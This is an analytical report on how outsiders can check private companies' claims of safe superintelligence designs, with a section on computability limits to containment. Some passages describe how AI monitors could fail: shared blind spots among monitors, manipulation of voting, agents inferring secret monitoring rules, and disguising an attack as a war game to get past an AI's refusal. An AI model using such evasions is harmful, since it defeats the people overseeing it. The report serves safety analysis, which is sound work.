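# Private companies' designs for safe superintelligence and how their safety claims can be verified

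## Superintelligence design proposals and what there is to verify

A design proposal for superintelligence describes how to build an AI system that outperforms people at essentially every cognitive task, whether or not any part of the system exists. Small companies and independent developers publish such proposals, and many of them say their design is safe. iQ Company, a research and consulting firm, writes on its website that it has invented the "world's safest and most powerful designs" for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The site offers consulting, a list of publications, some videos and, on its *Consulting* page, a pointer to ten free papers, but no system to test.

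"Safest" is also a comparison. Confirming it would require a measure that ranks unbuilt designs by safety, and the field has no accepted one. A reader can still work out what kind of thing the company is offering and what evidence that kind of thing could provide.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the broad range of intellectual work people do, though there is no settled threshold for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) groups the definitions in use into families. Some require that a machine be able to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. Others divide human cognition into ten domains, such as memory and reasoning, and adapt psychological tests to each. Still others are based on a measurable effect on the whole economy.

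The choice of definition matters because the same system can pass one definition and fail another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the example of a research team that claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People largely agreed on what the model did but argued over whether it counted as general intelligence. Many definitions also come from the companies that sell the models, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out, and those companies tend to define AGI in terms of their own model's strengths. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, neither named a definition or a test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed and found that no empirical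 test for AGI is generally accepted.

Craig Kaplan, founder of iQ Company, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform humans on any cognitive task. But in *Safe and Profitable SuperIntelligence*, Kaplan (2024) also suggests that the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program from 1956, arguably showed superintelligence in one very narrow domain. A pocket calculator would also meet that narrower standard. From here on, this report uses the broad definition, which is the one that matters for safety.

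A white paper is a document that an organisation publishes itself, without outside review, to present a design or a position. A preprint is a research paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, or without ever seeking it. In peer review, a journal or conference asks other researchers in the field to read a paper and advise on whether to publish it. These differences are easy to miss on a company's own page. iQ Company's *Research* list, for example, puts a chapter in a Springer conference volume and a cognitive science conference paper under the same heading as four white papers.

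Reproduction, replication and ablation all require a system that can be run. Reproducing a result means rerunning the developer's own code and data to see whether the result recurs. Replicating it means testing the same claim with independent code, data or staff, which can expose a mistake that the original code would repeat. An ablation removes or swaps one component to measure how much of the result it causes. William Chen, a co-founder of the start-up Sapient Intelligence, told Fortune that a change in architecture alone gave his company's small model its depth of reasoning. An ablation would test that claim by replacing the new architecture with an ordinary one, holding everything else fixed, and measuring how far the score falls.

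### Four things an outsider can check

Claims about safe superintelligence attach to four different kinds of object, and each admits its own evidence.

| What exists | What an outsider can do with it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An argument | Question the premises, look for missing steps, construct counterexamples | Whether anyone can build the thing it describes |
| A design specification | Check that the parts fit together and the rules cover the likely cases; prove properties of the specification; build a small version | How a full system behaves, and whether its builders follow the specification |
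| A released system | Reproduce, replicate and ablate results; set questions its developers have never seen; try to make it misbehave | Behaviour at larger scale and in settings nobody tried |
| A system in operation | Study incidents, patterns of use and monitoring records, so far as the operator shares them | Failures too rare to have happened yet, and the behaviour of the next version |

iQ Company has published an argument and parts of a design. Kaplan proposes a network on which many AI agents work together under common rules, and argues that each agent may be a black box so long as the network as a whole is transparent, much as a society keeps order without inspecting every citizen's brain. Anyone can examine that comparison at a desk, for instance by asking how well laws would restrain citizens who think a thousand times faster than the courts. The design itself is harder to examine.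 Kaplan writes that iQ has completed the work of turning the high-level description into a working system, but what he directs readers to is a set of abstracts, drawn from more than 1,800 pages of patent-pending inventions and disclosures. An engineer could not build the network from abstracts, or find the flaw that would stop it from working.

Integral AI, a start-up founded by two former Google researchers, announced in a press release that it had successfully tested "the world's first AGI-capable model" and mentioned an interactive sandbox to demonstrate it. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, in *AGI a Tokyo*, objected that the company had published neither detailed data nor reviewed papers that would allow an independent assessment. Some months later Lee, in *Ex-Google AI researcher launches robotics startup 'Integral AI' in Tokyo*, reported for Bloomberg that the 15-person company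 was seeking about $10 million to scale up the model and prepare it for a public launch planned for 2026. The model does not appear to have launched yet. Integral's claim is stronger than a claim about a design alone, because its engineers say they have run the model, but outsiders still have only the company's description to go on.

Sapient Intelligence has released code for its Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and is tiny by current standards. The founders' claims are nearly as bold as those of Integral's founders. *Two Gen Zers turned down millions from Elon Musk* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that they are confident theirs will be the first model to reach AGI. But outsiders can run the model and check the founders' claims about it.

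The large laboratories have systems in daily use. OpenAI began rolling out Astra to selected customers on 3 September 2026, with safeguards that it said would reduce security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic have since followed, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which the commentator Zvi lists in *AI #195*. Heavy use reveals failures that no tester thought to look for, but outsiders do not necessarily see more. The laboratories keep these models' inner workings private, so in one respect an outsider can learn more about Sapient's small model than about Astra. Zvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has begun to let some outside evaluators work inside the company. This narrows the gap, at least for those evaluators.

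Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), a well-funded company that former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has given the public almost nothing at any of these levels. Its short mission statement promises to advance capabilities quickly while its safety "always remains ahead", but contains no design. Nvidia invested in July 2026 after what SSI and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026) describes as "rare access" to closely guarded research. This was a limited check by competent people, but nobody else can repeat it, and Nvidia supplies the chips on which SSI will spend its money. A month later, Globes's *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* still called the company's operations a mystery.

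### Capability claims and safety claims

A capability claim is a statement about what a system can do. One success under fair conditions is enough to show that the system can do the task at all. Fair conditions require that the developer has not trained the system on the answers and that nobody secretly helps it. Even an honest test can produce two valid scores that measure slightly different things. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

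Evidence of capability also applies only to the system that produced it. Within days of the AGI statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but an internal model other than Astra had generated the proof, so AGI Society declined to treat it as evidence of Astra's abilities. iQ Company's history page calls its approach "battle-tested on Wall Street" because its forecasting platform, PredictWallStreet, contributed to a top-10 hedge fund performance in 2018. PredictWallStreet pooled human forecasts of share prices, so its record provides very little evidence about a network of superintelligent agents, and none about whether such a network would be safe.

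A safety claim holds that a system will not cause a stated kind of harm under any of a stated range of conditions. A single failure refutes the claim, but it can't be proved by successful tests, however many there are. If a system fails at a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance at 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So a tester who sees 1,000 clean runs can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A system that handles a million requests a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day. Even this limit holds only if the test runs are a random sample of the conditions the system will later meet, which they almost never are, because users find new prompts and developers attach new tools.

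Evaluators cannot test the worst harms directly either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of biological weapons. Evaluators cannot let an amateur try to build one with an AI's help, so they check whether the model can help the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. They then set the alert threshold below the dangerous level, to allow for the difference between passing the test and building a weapon.

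Researchers disagree about how much a reassuring result on such a test shows. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports the researcher Righetti's view that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe with respect to that risk. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a poor score is not strong evidence that the capability is missing, because testers have no principled way to know whether they have drawn out the best a model can do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) accepts this problem and proposes treating every score as a lower bound and adding a margin. Righetti's reading seems reasonable for a weak model that falls far short, but it becomes less reliable as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government,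 has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

The simplest argument that an AI system is safe is that it lacks the ability to do serious harm, which a poor score on a capability test can support. *Safety Cases* (2024) rates this argument as potentially strong for a system such as GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, provided the developer shows a wide safety margin. It rates the argument as weak for more capable systems, because an AI able to automate even half of cognitive tasks would probably also have some dangerous abilities. A company that promises a system better than people at everything cannot make this argument. It has to argue instead that the system will not do serious harm, or that something will stop it.

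Some companies make safety part of their capability claims. Integral AI's definition of AGI requires that a system learn "without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects", so announcing an AGI-capable model also means claiming that it is safe. A video of a robot learning a new skill is evidence only of the skill, though under this definition it looks like proof of safety too.

### What superintelligence adds to the difficulty

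The most obvious obstacle to verification is that the system does not exist yet. *Debating Superintelligence*, a DebateUS guide for student debaters and not a scientific authority, describes the resulting circular problem, in which the system must be proven safe before anyone may build it, but the proof requires building it first. Developers can partly avoid this by building and testing weaker versions, but the safety claim then depends on extrapolating to the stronger system, which may have abilities the weaker ones lacked.

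A superintelligence would know more than the people testing it, so they could no longer assume that their tests cover what it can do. This problem has begun to matter for systems well short of superintelligence. At Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that understanding exactly what models can do "gets harder" as they become more capable, as reported in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. Kaplan claims that iQ's design remains safe "even when humans can no longer keep pace", but no human could check that claim under those conditions.

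Finally, a failure may not be repeatable. Engineers learn from crashes by examining the wreck and recreating the conditions, but a network of many agents and people may never return to the state in which it went wrong. No one would be left to repeat the test after the worst failures the proposals discuss, such as human extinction.

### Judging a claim by its stage

An early design cannot have the evidence of a finished product, so it would be unfair to ask for it. If nobody could discuss safety without test results, only those with enough money to build first could take part. Integral had raised only about $5.5 million in total when Lee wrote about it. Kaplan also argues for publishing designs early by analogy with software engineering, where preventing a defect at the design stage costs less than finding it by testing afterwards.

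So a claim should be judged by the stage the design has reached. An early design can be excused for lacking evidence, but not for overstated wording. "If every agent sends its decisions through a shared log, an auditor can trace any decision" is a suitable claim for a specification, and readers can check it for flaws. So is Kaplan's concession that iQ's designs do not guarantee that a superintelligence's values will stay the same as it evolves. "Safest in the world" is a claim for a later stage, when there are systems to compare.

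A proposal that depends on hardware or training methods that don't exist yet can reasonably stay on paper for years. Kaplan says his design can use existing language models and agents, without spending billions on training new ones, and could deliver safe superintelligence "today". If that is right, a small company could build a small working version, and the lack of a public one two years after the white paper counts against his design more than it would against one that had to wait for new technology.

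## What the companies' design documents claim

iQ Company has told the public more about how its superintelligence would work than Integral AI or SSI has about theirs. In the 2024 white paper, Kaplan sets out three problems that he thinks a safe design has to solve. Nobody can see how today's large language models reach their answers, which he calls the transparency problem. Developers therefore can't design safety into these models and have to patch them after training (the design problem). And even a system that starts out safe may change its goals once it is far smarter than people (the alignment problem).

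Kaplan's most convincing argument is his criticism of patching. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. Kaplan compares this to Whack-a-Mole, because the raters discourage one harmful answer at a time while users keep finding new ways to ask, such as presenting a request for bioweapon instructions as research for a novel. But the weakness of the usual method isn't evidence for a different one, so iQ's safety claim has to rest on its own mechanism.

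### How iQ's network would work

Kaplan's basic unit is the Advanced Autonomous Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an AI agent that people can train and customise. Each AAAI may be a black box, such as an ordinary language model, but all of them cooperate through a common symbolic architecture. Symbolic AI is an older approach in which programmers wrote knowledge down as explicit rules that anyone could read. Auditors would therefore be able to follow how the agents work together, even if they couldn't follow the reasoning inside each one.

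*AGI Architecture Takes Human-Centred Approach for Collaborative Future*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site Coin Insider, describes the steps based on one of iQ's patent applications. In its account, a user submits a problem, and a language model translates it into a shared problem-solving format and breaks it into sub-problems. The system passes these to people with the right skills, who work on them alongside AI agents. It then combines the partial answers, and the user accepts or rejects the result. Contributors earn rewards and a reputation score, and a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter, records every step. Coin Insider's *New Patent for Personalised SuperIntelligence (PSI) Ensures Safer AI Development*, which covers another application, reports that the agents also monitor one another and flag suspicious behaviour for review.

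Kaplan says that this makes the system safe by design, with testing needed only to confirm it. But software engineers can prevent defects only when they know what counts as one. A programmer writing payroll software knows what it should pay each employee. For a superintelligence, someone would have to specify which actions the network forbids, and the white paper contains no such rules. Kaplan mentions "numerous safety features" and refers readers to a 142-page patent application for them.

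### What an auditor could see

In *Safe and Responsible SuperIntelligence with Dr. Craig Kaplan*, an episode of the podcast *Conversations with Zena, my AI Colleague*, Kaplan uses "transparency" to mean that everyone could see an agent's actions and its messages to other agents, and that auditors could review the record if something went wrong.

After an accident, a complete record could help investigators trace which agent proposed what and who approved it. Kaplan also claims that the network would be predictable, but that doesn't follow from having a complete record. A bank records every transfer and still can't tell which customer will commit fraud next month. An auditor of iQ's network might see that an agent recommended closing a valve, and the reason it gave, without knowing whether that was the real reason.

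The record would also be far too long for people to read. Kaplan envisions a network of potentially millions of people and agents. If one million agents each sent one message a minute, they would produce 1.44 billion messages a day. An auditor who checks one message every ten seconds for eight hours gets through 2,880, so reading each day's messages once would take 500,000 auditors.

Kaplan answers that agents would check each other, even when they think thousands of times faster than people. Yet in the white paper he objects to Constitutional AI, a method in which one model checks another against a written set of principles, because it makes AI responsible for AI safety. His own design also does this once people can't keep up with the agents. He could reply that many agents with different owners and values are harder to fool than one model following one company's principles, which is a good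 reply if the agents really are different.

If five monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, all five miss the same action once in 100,000 cases (0.1<sup>5</sup>). But if all the monitors run on the same language model, and that model has a blind spot covering 2% of harmful actions, at least 2% get through no matter how many monitors the network adds. Kaplan's network would run on existing language models, and only a few companies make the best ones, so shared blind spots seem likely.

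### Voting on values

Everyone in the network, together with their AI agents, would have a vote on its ethics and behaviour. On the podcast, Kaplan adds that each person's agent would learn that person's values, so that a handful of people at an AI company would not make ethical decisions for eight billion others.

The white paper contains no voting rule, and the choice of rule matters a great deal. Software agents are easy to copy, so if every agent has a vote, someone who runs a thousand agents has a thousand votes. If only people can vote, the network needs a reliable way to tell who is a person. The network also needs limits on what a majority may decide, since the people who join may not resemble those who don't, and could vote for something that harms the people outside it. Kaplan writes that iQ has developed many methods for resolving conflicts between values, but he describes none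 of them in the white paper.

Kaplan himself cites a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern machine learning, that a superintelligence could manipulate people as easily as an adult manipulates a two-year-old. If so, it could also manipulate how people vote, and auditors could check every ballot without finding anything wrong.

### "Safe even when humans can no longer keep pace"

The white paper's strongest claim is that the design stays safe however fast the system thinks, but three paragraphs earlier Kaplan concedes that the system's values may change.

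The two statements are compatible only if something would keep the network safe after its values had changed for the worse. Kaplan says that the designs provide mechanisms to update the system's alignment and to police bad agents, even agents that are faster and more intelligent than people. The strongest claim therefore depends almost entirely on those mechanisms, and the white paper doesn't explain how they work. On the podcast, Kaplan agreed with the host, David Espindola, that controlling an intelligence far smarter than people would be "very difficult, if not impossible", and he thinks the network's design has to keep it safe instead.

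Agents can police each other only if those doing the policing are at least as capable as those misbehaving. Kaplan claims that the network will always be more powerful and intelligent than any of its components, which would meet this condition. As a general statement about groups, the claim is false. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move. Groups can beat their best members at some tasks, and Kaplan's stock-forecasting work relied on pooling many ordinary judgements, but at other tasks a group does worse than its best member would alone. If one agent in the network became much more capable than the rest, Kaplan's argument gives no reason to think that the rest could stop it.

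Kaplan also expects the first system of this kind to keep improving itself, perhaps until it dominates its competitors, and he offers this as a reason to expect large profits. A change in the system's values would also do the most damage in this situation, because no rival system would be strong enough to respond.

### Patents as evidence

Kaplan individually cites three of iQ's pending patent applications, which cover the shared architecture, the safety features and the methods for alignment. Together they have 545 pages and 83 figures, so iQ has written down much more than the white paper contains.

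iQ Company's own summaries of its patent applications add very little. Its *AI & AGI Patents Pending* lists ten applications, with one to three sentences on each. The longest of the three that Kaplan cites, *System and Methods for Safe Alignment of SuperIntelligence* (PCT/US2024/020334), has 226 pages and 80 claims, the numbered statements of what an inventor wants exclusive rights to. In its summary, the company says that superintelligence will exceed human abilities in almost every cognitive activity, so designers must make sure it aligns, and stays aligned, with human values. It doesn't explain how. The summary of another application describes adding self-awareness and "increased autonomy" to the earlier systems, which sounds more like a new risk than a safeguard.

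The full applications should be more informative. "PCT" stands for the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an inventor seek protection in many countries through a single filing. The World Intellectual Property Organization normally publishes PCT applications 18 months after the first filing date, so an engineer should by now be able to look up iQ's by number. The blockchain, reputation scores and agents that monitor each other that Coin Insider describes all come from two of these filings. Coin Insider reports no measurement of how well any part of the design works.

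Even a granted patent would be weak evidence of safety. Patent examiners assess whether an invention is new, useful and not obvious to a specialist, and whether the application describes it well enough for a specialist to make and use it. They don't assess whether the invention would be safe. The description requirement is the most relevant to iQ's claims, because an application that no engineer could follow should fail it. But examiners work from documents and rarely ask to see a working model.

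Patent examiners assess what a patent's claims cover, regardless of its title. An inventor might get a valid patent on a method for dividing problems among agents and recording their answers, even if no network built that way ever became superintelligent.

iQ lists all ten applications as pending. A PCT application never turns into a patent by itself, since only national and regional offices grant patents. The patents that the company lists as granted cover such things as online forecasting, message boards and database reports. The headline in Coin Insider nevertheless credited a "new patent" with ensuring safer AI development, although the article goes on to say what might happen if the patent is approved.

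Patent offices have long published bold claims about AI. In *Human Level Artificial Intelligence Software Application*, Kwok (2008) sought a US patent on a method of creating human-level AI, with a program that would, among other things, predict the future. In an earlier application, *Universal artificial intelligence software program*, the inventor promised that the design would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Publication does not show that anyone at the patent office believed these claims.

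iQ has also published a conference chapter and the ten free white papers. On its consulting page, iQ Company calls the free material "basic designs". It charges for help with implementation, so it has a commercial reason to leave out of the free papers some of what an engineer would need.

### Integral AI's three criteria

Integral AI announced its "AGI-capable model" in December 2025 and judged it by three criteria the company had chosen itself. The model must teach itself new skills in unfamiliar domains, without existing datasets or human help. It must do this without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects, a criterion Integral calls "Safe and Reliable Mastery". And it must use no more energy to learn a skill than a person would.

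The energy criterion is the easiest to test. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it uses about 2 kilowatt-hours in 100 hours of practice. A single data-centre chip drawing 700 watts uses that much in less than three hours. Counting the whole human body, at about 100 watts, raises the limit to 10 kilowatt-hours, or around 14 hours on the chip. Integral would also have to say whether the energy used in the model's original training counts, and if so, whether the energy a person used in childhood does too. Anyone with a meter could check the claim once those choices were settled, but the announcement gives no energy figures.

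"Safe and Reliable Mastery" is much harder to apply. No learner could meet it if it were taken literally. A child learning to cook burns things, and a robot will too. Integral may have a weaker standard in mind, such as no injuries and no damage above a certain cost, but the announcement doesn't state one. The criterion also covers only the learning, so a robot that learned to pick locks without breaking anything or hurting anyone would pass, whatever its owner did with the skill afterwards.

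As evidence, Integral reported that robots had learned new skills in real settings without human supervision. It did not say how many robots or skills it had tested, or how often the robots failed. The company also said the model was "still in its infancy". The model has not been publicly launched, so the interactive sandbox in the announcement remains the closest thing to a demonstration.

Integral's chief executive, Jad Tarifi, explained more of the design in an interview. Danaylov (2025), in *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?*, gives a sympathetic summary and calls the AGI claim credible. Tarifi says the model builds a compressed internal picture of the world, uses it to plan and act, and generates its own training data from the results. It also keeps updating its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. To stay aligned with people, it simulates possible futures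 and chooses actions that increase human freedom, by which Tarifi means people's ability to know, choose, act and renew themselves.

This proposal is specific enough to criticize. One person's freedom often limits another's, so somebody has to decide how the system should weigh them. A lock on a medicine cabinet reduces a child's freedom today but may preserve much of it later, and the system would judge the lock correctly only if its simulation of the world included poisoning. If the simulation is wrong, the system can choose a harmful action and rate it highly. The constant updating also makes safety testing harder, because a test describes the model as it was that day, and this model is designed to be different a week later.

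### Safe Superintelligence's promise

SSI says in its mission statement that it works on safety and capabilities "in tandem" and will solve both through engineering and scientific breakthroughs. It also promises that safety "always remains ahead", but it has published no design, so readers can judge that promise only by its wording.

SSI's promise to keep safety "ahead" of capability implies that the two can be compared on one scale, but nobody has such a scale, so nothing would count as breaking the promise. SSI could make the promise precise by adopting a rule, for instance that it will not train a more capable model until the current one has passed tests that the company fixed in advance. Outsiders with access to the results could then tell if SSI broke the rule.

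SSI calls itself a "straight-shot" laboratory, with safe superintelligence as its only product. It argues that this frees it from the distraction of product cycles and protects its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. Avoiding that pressure is sensible, but outsiders test a company's models through its products. If SSI released nothing until it had a superintelligence, the first system outsiders could test would be the most dangerous one it had built.

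In August 2026 the Israeli press reported that SSI might soon unveil a language model. If it does, outsiders other than Nvidia will have something to examine for the first time. Testing it would not show how SSI plans to keep a superintelligence safe, however.

### Wang's 47 measures

Weibing Wang, an independent researcher in China, posted a full proposal as a preprint, *A Comprehensive Solution for the Safety and Controllability of Artificial Superintelligence* (2024). Wang proposes 47 safety measures in 11 categories and rates each for its benefit, cost and the resistance it would meet, to set priorities.

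Wang's plan starts from the claim that an AI would need harmful goals, concealed intentions and strong power to threaten human survival. "Power" includes intelligence, access to information systems, influence over people, money, and control of anything usable as a weapon. Alignment is meant to prevent harmful goals, monitoring to expose concealed intentions, and "power security" to stop an AI from acquiring power illicitly. Wang also proposes keeping a balance of power by spreading power among AIs, spreading it among people, restricting AI development and enhancing human intelligence.

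Wang says that a catastrophe needs all three conditions, so a plausible catastrophe that lacked any one of them would refute the claim. Concealment looks like the weakest of the three. Wang assumes that people who discovered an AI's malicious intentions in time would stop it, but they might disagree about the danger, or fear that a rival country would carry on without them. One of Wang's own examples is ChaosGPT, a 2023 AI agent whose developer gave it the goal of destroying humanity. Nobody concealed that goal, and ChaosGPT was harmless only because it wasn't very capable. A stronger agent with powerful backers might not need to hide its goal either. Wang also considers it very unlikely that a highly intelligent AI with benign goals would cause a catastrophe by mistake. A reader could reasonably dispute that too, because two such systems might misread each other's intentions and escalate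 a conflict.

Wang's claims are specific enough for a reader to raise these objections, which is a point in the proposal's favour. The ratings are less solid because they are one person's judgement. A simple check would be to have several specialists rate the same measures without seeing Wang's scores.

One of Wang's examples is also a problem for iQ's design. If an AI might refuse to direct a real attack, a user could convert live battlefield information into what looks like a war game, ask the AI for winning moves, and convert the moves back into orders. Everyone could see each of the AI's actions, but each would look like a move in a game. iQ's network would divide a problem among different workers, so each might know even less about what the whole was for.

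### Which claims could turn out to be false

A test can count for or against a claim only if the claim is precise enough to be false. The table shows whether each of the main claims above meets this standard.

| Claim | Precise enough to be false? | What would test it | What the developer has released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan: existing models can deliver safe superintelligence today | Partly; "safe" needs a definition | Build the network | White paper and patent material, but no public working version |
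| Kaplan: the network is always more intelligent than any component | Yes | Compare the network with its best single member on the same tasks | The claim, without results from a network of AI agents |
| Kaplan: the design stays safe when people can't keep pace | No; the white paper does not list the harms it excludes | List the harms, then plant misbehaving agents in a small, fast network and count how many the others stop | No test results |
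| Integral AI: learning a skill takes no more energy than a person needs | Nearly; Integral must say which energy counts | Meter the system on skills that outsiders choose | No energy figures |
| Integral AI: the system learns without catastrophic risks or side effects | Only if "without" means none at all, and then one accident refutes it | Set limits on harm and record every incident | A description of robot tests, without data |
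| SSI: safety always remains ahead of capabilities | No; there is no common scale | Publish thresholds before training and results afterwards | A mission statement |
| Wang: a catastrophe needs harmful goals, concealment and strong power | Yes | Look for a plausible scenario that lacks one | The full argument |

The broadest safety promises are the hardest to test. Kaplan's claim about collective intelligence and Integral's claim about energy are much easier to check, but neither would show that a system is safe, even if true.

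### Reasons for secrecy and what companies could still publish

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some details. A trade secret loses its legal protection once its owner publishes it, and a small company may own little else of value. In many countries, inventors lose the right to patent an idea if they publish it before filing. Detailed instructions for building a very capable system could also help people copy its capabilities without its safeguards, and a list of everything the monitors look for would help attackers evade them.

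Some of these reasons are temporary. Once a company has filed a patent application, publishing the contents no longer endangers it, and the contents stop being a trade secret when the patent office publishes them. iQ filed its applications years ago, so neither reason explains why its public summaries are so short.

The danger of misuse lasts longer. It is a problem for a company like iQ, which says its safety comes from the architecture itself, because explaining how the system stays safe might mean explaining how to build it. But keeping the monitoring secret would be a poor defence against a superintelligence. Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A network meant to police agents smarter than people should meet a similar standard, because those agents could probably work out the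 rules themselves.

The companies could publish much of what readers need to check their safety claims while revealing little about how to build anything. iQ could publish its voting rule and the list of harms that it means by "safe". Integral could publish the numbers of robots, skills, attempts and accidents in its tests. SSI could say which test results would make it stop training a model. A company worried that publishing its test questions would spoil them could publish a cryptographic hash before testing, a short code computed from the document that reveals nothing useful about its contents. When the company later released the questions, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the company had not changed them to suit the results.

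## What proof and theoretical argument can establish

A system can pass every test and still fail in rare cases, but a mathematical proof can cover every case at once. For example, a proof can show that the sum of any two even numbers is even without anyone checking each pair. Kaplan's claim that a network of agents stays safe however fast it thinks covers far more situations than anyone could test, so supporting it would take something close to a proof. Some researchers argue that no such proof can exist for a superintelligence, while others have sketched how to produce one.

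### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The argument against guaranteed safety starts with a proof that the mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936. Some computer programs finish and others run forever, and Turing proved that no checker can correctly tell which will happen for every program and every input.

If someone did write a perfect checker, a programmer could use it to write a second program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would finish when given its own text as input. It then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops at once if the answer is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it runs forever if the checker predicts that it will finish, and it finishes if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect one can't exist.

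Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that the same is true of any question about what a program computes, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. For example, no checker can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same answers, or for every program whether it accepts exactly one password. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines.

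### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to safety. The argument starts by assuming a checker that always correctly predicts whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. For any program T and input I, one can write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful. The new program reaches its harmful step only if T finishes. A perfect harm checker could therefore be used to determine whether any program finishes on any input, which Turing proved impossible.

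This result about arbitrary programs is correct. To extend it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program on any input and must have at least one harmful action available to it. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the "containment problem", which is to block the machine whenever it would harm people and let it run otherwise.

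The second half of that definition matters because refusing to switch on any superintelligence would prevent all the harm without anyone having to judge which runs are harmful. The theorem rules out a perfect method for separating harmful runs from harmless ones. That result is much narrower than the claim in the headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

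### What the theorem leaves open

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes the most important objection. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, but engineers want to know about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

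Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard containment would be, but busy beavers also illustrate this objection. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general procedure can identify them all. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), an earlier version of the article, mentions about 40 five-state programs that researchers believed, but had not proved, would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration determined whether each five-state program stops, and a computer checked the proof. Whether some six-state programs stop depends on problems that resemble famous unsolved ones, so even a tiny particular program can still be very hard to analyse.

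Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection, which is why they assume that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER replies that engineers could build the AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. That restriction may be unnecessary, because being able to run any program doesn't make an AI able to take any action. A web browser, for example, runs whatever code a website sends it, but its designers can put that code in a sandbox that gives it no way to delete the user's files. If the sandbox is simple enough, they can prove that no code can escape, without having to predict what any of it will do.

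A second way around the theorem is to let the checker abstain. Such a checker approves a program only when it has a proof of safety, so it never approves a harmful program, but it also turns away safe programs that it can't prove safe. Compilers already work like this. They restrict how programmers may write a program so that certain properties become checkable, as *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) notes in drawing a lesson for physics. Alfonseca and colleagues write that, at best, people would have to accept a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. That is true of a checker that must give a verdict on every machine, but one that may abstain can avoid ever approving a harmful machine.

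Abstaining is less of a problem when developers who want approval write code that is easy to check, but a gatekeeper judging strangers' code can't count on that. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends the impossibility result to this situation, covering actions such as publishing something as well as the answers a program returns. iQ's network would be in a similar position, because Kaplan wants it to accept agents trained by many different people, including more powerful agents that don't exist yet. Nobody can currently prove that a large language model is safe in any broad sense, so a gatekeeper that demanded proof would turn them all away. The network would have to admit agents it can't certify and limit what they can do.

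The impossibility theorem refutes any company's claim that it can certify every AI system without ever making a mistake or abstaining. It doesn't rule out a company's claim to have proved one stated property of one system that it built to be checkable, so readers would have to examine the proof. Such a company should take seriously CSER's caution that being able to predict what a program will do in principle is very different from being able to do it in practice, and that complex programs often have consequences nobody intended.

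### A stronger claim from 2026

Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) goes further than Alfonseca and colleagues. It concludes that a system can't be both truly general and certifiably safe over time, and that better engineering will never change this. The paper is a June 2026 preprint and names no journal or conference that has reviewed it.

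The first part of the paper is about systems that don't change. For systems with unlimited inputs, Gumbau Mezquita relies on Rice's theorem. Real computers are finite, however, and Gumbau Mezquita concedes that someone could check any one fixed, finite system by going through all its states. This is impractical, since a computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 2<sup>8,000,000,000</sup> possible states. The paper then uses a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot to show that no procedure can certify a property across *all* possible finite systems. But a company selling one system on known hardware doesn't need a certificate that covers every possible computer.

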